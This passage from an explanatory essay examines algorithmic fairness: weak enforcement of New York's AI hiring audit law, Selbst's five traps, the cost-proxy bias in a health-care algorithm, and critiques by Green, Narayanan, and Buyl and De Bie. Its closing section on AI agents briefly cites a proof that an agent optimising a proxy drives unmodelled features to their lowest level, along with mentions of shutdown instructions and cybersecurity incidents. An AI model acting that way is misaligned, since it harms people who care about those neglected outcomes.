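The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote their paper. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75 per cent of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

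The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including training staff to handle complaints and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools. In August 2026 the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still described the comptroller's report as one of the main recent developments for employers that use AI. By November the department had more money and staff, and WilmerHale told clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect tougher enforcement under Sam Levine, who had been the department's commissioner for ten months. That forecast covers the department's work in general, so it is only weak evidence that hiring tools will receive more attention.

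Stricter enforcement could produce more audits with fewer obvious errors. It could not make an employer replace a tool with a low impact ratio, because Local Law 144 only requires the employer to publish the ratio. An applicant who thought the tool had discriminated against her would have to rely on other laws, and an audit based on combined or invented data would give her little evidence about the employer that rejected her.

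## What formal models leave out, according to critics and practitioners

A job applicant wants to know whether the employer will treat her fairly, but an audit under New York's law measures how a tool treats groups of candidates. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and workplaces, and that calling software fair on its own is a category error. Even a correct proof about the software can reveal little about the institution that uses it.

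### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues, who work on fairness in machine learning themselves, describe five traps for researchers who leave out the social setting.

The framing trap is failing to model the whole system that ought to be fair. For example, a developer's guarantee about racial gaps in a risk tool can fail if judges follow the tool only some of the time, as judges in Kentucky did.

The portability trap is the mistake of moving a solution to a setting it does not suit. Programmers prize reusable code, so they may use the same method to predict reoffending, loan default and poor performance at work. Selbst and colleagues compare this to light bulbs and generators that engineers developed in France. The equipment failed in West Africa, partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for electricity.

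The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. A measure of outcomes cannot distinguish an employer who illegally fires someone because of her race from one who fires her for a lawful reason, because she loses her job either way. Even the four-fifths rule is only the first step in a legal argument. The employer can reply that its hiring test is related to the job, and the applicant can then try to show that an equally effective, less discriminatory test exists.

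The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the people around it. For example, a risk score used at sentencing estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The score is relevant to only one of at least seven purposes of punishment, locking up dangerous people, and judges who see it may give less weight to others, such as rehabilitation.

The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best answer may not involve technology. A court that tries to predict missed hearings more fairly may never ask whether people miss them because they are poor. If poverty is the reason, paying bus fares might help more than better predictions.

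Avoiding one trap can make another more likely. For example, a model that includes a particular court's judges and rules will be less useful in other courts. Selbst and colleagues accept that including everything would defeat the purpose of abstraction. They suggest including at least one social element, such as the judge, and saying exactly which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers. Most developers could do this, but avoiding solutionism is harder because someone must have the authority to decide against building the tool.

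### When the target is wrong

The best-known example of a badly chosen target variable comes from health care. American hospitals use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for extra help. According to a research summary on Longterm Wiki, one such algorithm automatically selected patients with risk scores at or above the 97th percentile, and those between the 55th and 96th might also get a place, depending on what their doctor said.

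Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared the health of Black and white patients with the same risk score. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients in the highest-risk category, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of care instead of illness, and because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

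Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year per chronic illness on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A model that predicts costs perfectly will give the same score to a white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five, since both cost $8,000. The scores are calibrated within both groups, so comparing predicted with actual costs will show no error. If the model predicted the number of illnesses instead, the Black patient would have the higher score.

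To estimate the bias's effect on Black patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced patients above the threshold with less healthy Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, though a model with a new target would not necessarily achieve that. The researchers also tried several other algorithms and judged each by how much it reduced the excess illness among Black patients with a given score. A target based on diagnoses could have a milder form of the same fault, because people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses.

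The same could be true of risk scores used in court, which predict arrests rather than crimes. But a hospital can measure its patients' blood pressure, whereas nobody has a full record of crimes that didn't lead to an arrest.

### A perfect score in an unequal society

Even a tool that predicted the right outcome without error could do harm. With Broward County's base rates, it would flag 510 of every 1,000 Black defendants and 390 of every 1,000 white ones. It would meet all three conditions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, since perfect prediction is one of the theorem's two exceptions. But if the county detained everyone the tool flagged, the county would still jail a much larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants.

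Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues against what he calls formal fairness, which requires only that similar people receive similar treatment at the moment of decision. Green believes that Black defendants have a higher average risk because discrimination has shaped the conditions they live in. Using a perfect tool would punish them for those conditions while appearing fair. His alternative, substantive fairness, also takes into account why the groups differ and how the decision affects people.

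Green therefore proposes two kinds of reform. The first is meant to narrow the difference before anyone reaches court, through better access to education, welfare and housing. The second is meant to make a high score less harmful, by detaining fewer people or responding to risk with support. He cites places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no rise in reoffending. Algorithms could assist with either kind, for example by helping states clear old criminal records.

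Defenders of formal fairness say that algorithms force officials to state how they weigh competing goals. Green replies that this makes a narrow choice clearer but hides the alternatives. If county officials study only how to divide mistakes between groups, they may never ask whether they need to detain so many people.

Green's argument is consistent with the theorem. His first kind of reform tries to equalise base rates, which is the theorem's other exception. The theorem therefore supports his claim that a court cannot remove the conflict by adjusting its tool. But better schools will take years to affect base rates, and Green offers little guidance to a judge deciding tomorrow whom to release. Unless the county stops detaining people altogether, it will still have to choose which errors to equalise, although fewer people will suffer from the choice.

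### Whether fairness is the right question

Narayanan (2025) co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and describes the experience as an exercise in disillusionment. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, he asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. They could still object to jailing people for crimes they have not committed, or to scores that defendants cannot understand or challenge, and a comparison between groups captures neither objection.

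Narayanan's stronger example is hiring software, whose vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits. He knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers check whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one tool that rates video interviews, adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate greatly raised the score. A useless tool can easily pass a bias audit, as the random scores in one New York audit illustrate.

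Narayanan proposes studying the whole "algorithmic bureaucracy", meaning the organisation that sets goals, turns them into rules and applies the rules to people. This includes how the organisation spends its budget. Suppose a city has $1 million for grants of $1,000 and, without a predictive model, 60 per cent of the grants go to households in serious need, so it reaches 600 such households. If a model costs $200,000, the city can make only 800 grants, and 75 per cent of them must go to households in serious need to reach the same 600. Narayanan cites research showing that under certain conditions, expanding access does more good than improving prediction.

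Another question is how much risk justifies detention. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Narayanan reports that the answers implied even a short time in jail is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people who should be detained. If that is right, a county should stop detaining people based on risk predictions, even if it has equalised its error rates. Asking the question differently could give a different answer, and estimates that Chouldechova cites suggest much lower thresholds for detention.

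Narayanan also co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), which criticises using machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them on that basis. He draws on it to argue that a model needs an explicit goal from the start, but officials have no principled way to set one. They usually discover how much they value competing goals by comparing actual policies. One study found that giving scarce Covid vaccines to the most socially active people would save far more lives than giving them to the oldest. Wang and colleagues thought the vaccine policy the United States adopted balanced several values notably well, and these could include a duty to protect the frail. They suggest combining predictions with simple categories, such as age or occupation, that officials can debate openly.

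Prediction can also be the wrong basis for deciding who needs help. Narayanan describes two students with the same risk of dropping out, one who is struggling and one who plans to start a company. Tutoring would help only the first, so even with perfect predictions of dropout risk, a college would not know which students to tutor.

Narayanan acknowledges some successes. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased recruiting tool, Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, and British police altered a tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He finds it surprisingly hard to name many more, though this is an informed impression rather than a systematic count.

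### What the definitions are still good for

The health-care study gives strong reasons both to distrust a formal measure and to have one. The researchers found the bias by checking whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. This applies the idea behind calibration within groups, using illness as the outcome instead of cost.

Without such measures, software is also hard to compare with the people it replaces. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias by analysing their flags as well as Smart Check's. Narayanan himself notes that bias is easier to measure in a central automated system than in many scattered human decisions.

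A fairness measure also needs a statistical test. Suppose a tool selects half of all male applicants, and each of ten female applicants has a 50 per cent chance of selection. About 17 per cent of the time, the tool will select three or fewer of the women and fall below the four-fifths threshold by chance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes tests that adapt to the size of each group and show when a group is too small to support a conclusion. These tests would make audits like New York's more informative, but would not show whether the tools work.

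Formal models can also include more of the surrounding institution. Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader, reprint an article in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus recommend causal models, diagrams whose arrows show what affects what. For example, a diagram might show that a scholarship lets a single parent work fewer hours and study more, which improves her grades and helps her get into law school. A regulator could use the diagram to estimate how a new rule for awarding scholarships would affect admissions years later. But different diagrams can fit the same data, so the modeller needs experiments or expert knowledge to choose between them. A diagram also can't settle a political disagreement about what the scholarship is for.

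Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, take a middle position. They list eight limits of technical methods, including unreliable records, missing data on sensitive traits, and companies that choose whichever definition suits them. One limit is easy to see with numbers. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a loan, and the lender approves these numbers:

| | Women | Men | Approval rate |
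|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned applicants | 70 | 30 | 50% |
| Darker-skinned applicants | 30 | 70 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Tests by gender and by skin colour can each show no gap even when darker-skinned women do much worse than darker-skinned men. Hans de Zwart feared this kind of hidden bias in Amsterdam. Testing every combination of traits would reveal it, but as traits are added, the groups soon become too small to measure reliably.

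Buyl and De Bie conclude that technical methods cannot achieve fairness alone but are still valuable as part of a wider effort. They note that many of the limits apply to fairness itself, whoever makes the decision. Returning a decision to caseworkers does not give a city better records or an agreed definition of fairness. This position fits the evidence better than rejecting formal measures, because a measure can reveal a problem even when it cannot show that a system is fair.

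### How practitioners handle assumptions

Critics have tried to make these ideas usable for developers. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns the five traps into questions, such as whether a product might change people's behaviour in unintended ways. An interview study suggests that such questions may get little thought.

In interviews for *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025), 22 people who work with machine learning described how they deal with assumptions. The researchers chose them from 52 who answered a call on Slack and LinkedIn. The participants were engineers, data scientists, managers and a few designers, ethicists and academics. Sixteen were men, and 18 were in the Global North. The interviews lasted about an hour, and participants also commented on extracts from the documentation of three language models.

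Participants disagreed about what an assumption is. Some saw assumptions as fixed starting points outside the technical work. One developer said the most basic assumption was that "human behavior can be modeled with numbers", since without it there would be no work to do. Others saw assumptions as part of particular choices about data, models or business goals, which made the assumptions easier to examine.

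Most practitioners looked for assumptions only when something went wrong or looked odd. One technical lead said his team re-examines its data when a model performs better than expected. This habit would not have exposed the problem with the health-care algorithm, because its accurate cost predictions would not have surprised anyone.

Written records were often poor. Participants said people forget assumptions they do not write down immediately, and one data scientist treated the safety reports that accompany language models as "terms and conditions". A designer described a risk questionnaire that critics said would let a team build a horrific system as long as it wrote a plan for controlling the risks. A machine learning scientist had replaced exact confidence scores with high, medium and low because users would read too much into the difference between 0.95 and 0.97. But users can disagree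 about what "high" means, a problem also seen in courts that use risk categories.

Mothilal and colleagues recommend recording each assumption with the conclusion it supports. A hospital might write, "We predict cost because we want to find the sickest patients." A reader would then naturally ask whether equally sick patients cost the same. The researchers did not test whether this method leads to better systems.

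The study cannot show how common these habits are. The sample was small and not statistically representative, and people who volunteer to discuss assumptions probably think about them more than their colleagues do. The interviews also relied on what participants remembered and were willing to say. The researchers acknowledge that direct questions can miss assumptions people do not know they are making, and these may be the most dangerous.

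### The traps in models of agents and assistants

Selbst and colleagues wrote about fairness, not AI agents. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) is the closest criticism of agent models, and it raises similar problems without using the five traps.

The framing trap applies to formal models of AI risk. Dobbe and colleagues draw on safety engineering, which treats safety as a result of how machines, people and procedures interact. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, for example, the harm depended on a faulty network configuration as well as on how the models behaved.

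Stuart Russell has proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain about what they are, and learn them from people's behaviour. In their main argument, Dobbe and colleagues object that behaviour can be hard to observe without intrusive surveillance, and that sometimes there is no settled preference to learn. For example, a delivery company could study a city's residents for years without discovering how much drone noise is acceptable, because the residents have never agreed on a standard. More data reduce uncertainty only about preferences that already exist, and the residents would have to create a shared standard by arguing and voting.

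This objection weakens some agent models more than others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure a robot's performance by one true value function, which a divided city does not have. But they also prove that the robot reduces every feature missing from its proxy to the lowest possible level. That proof does not require everyone to agree, so anyone who cares about a missing feature has reason to worry.

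Models of agents often handle ripple effects better than models of scores do, because game theory is about how people respond to one another. In one of Mattsson and colleagues' games, an attacker changes his plan because he knows the defender has an AI adviser. But these models cover only the responses their builders include, and Dobbe and colleagues argue that developing a system can itself create new social situations, which the builders may not have thought to include.

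There is less evidence about whether a theorem about agents still applies when the setting changes. Google DeepMind has cautioned about reusing its shutdown instructions in other settings, but that caution concerns a remedy rather than a theorem.

A formal model can avoid solutionism. Jones's planner, for example, can decide never to use AI, but it makes that decision on everyone's behalf. Dobbe and colleagues want the people a system affects to be able to object to its goals, and developers to treat those objections as a reason to change the design or abandon it.
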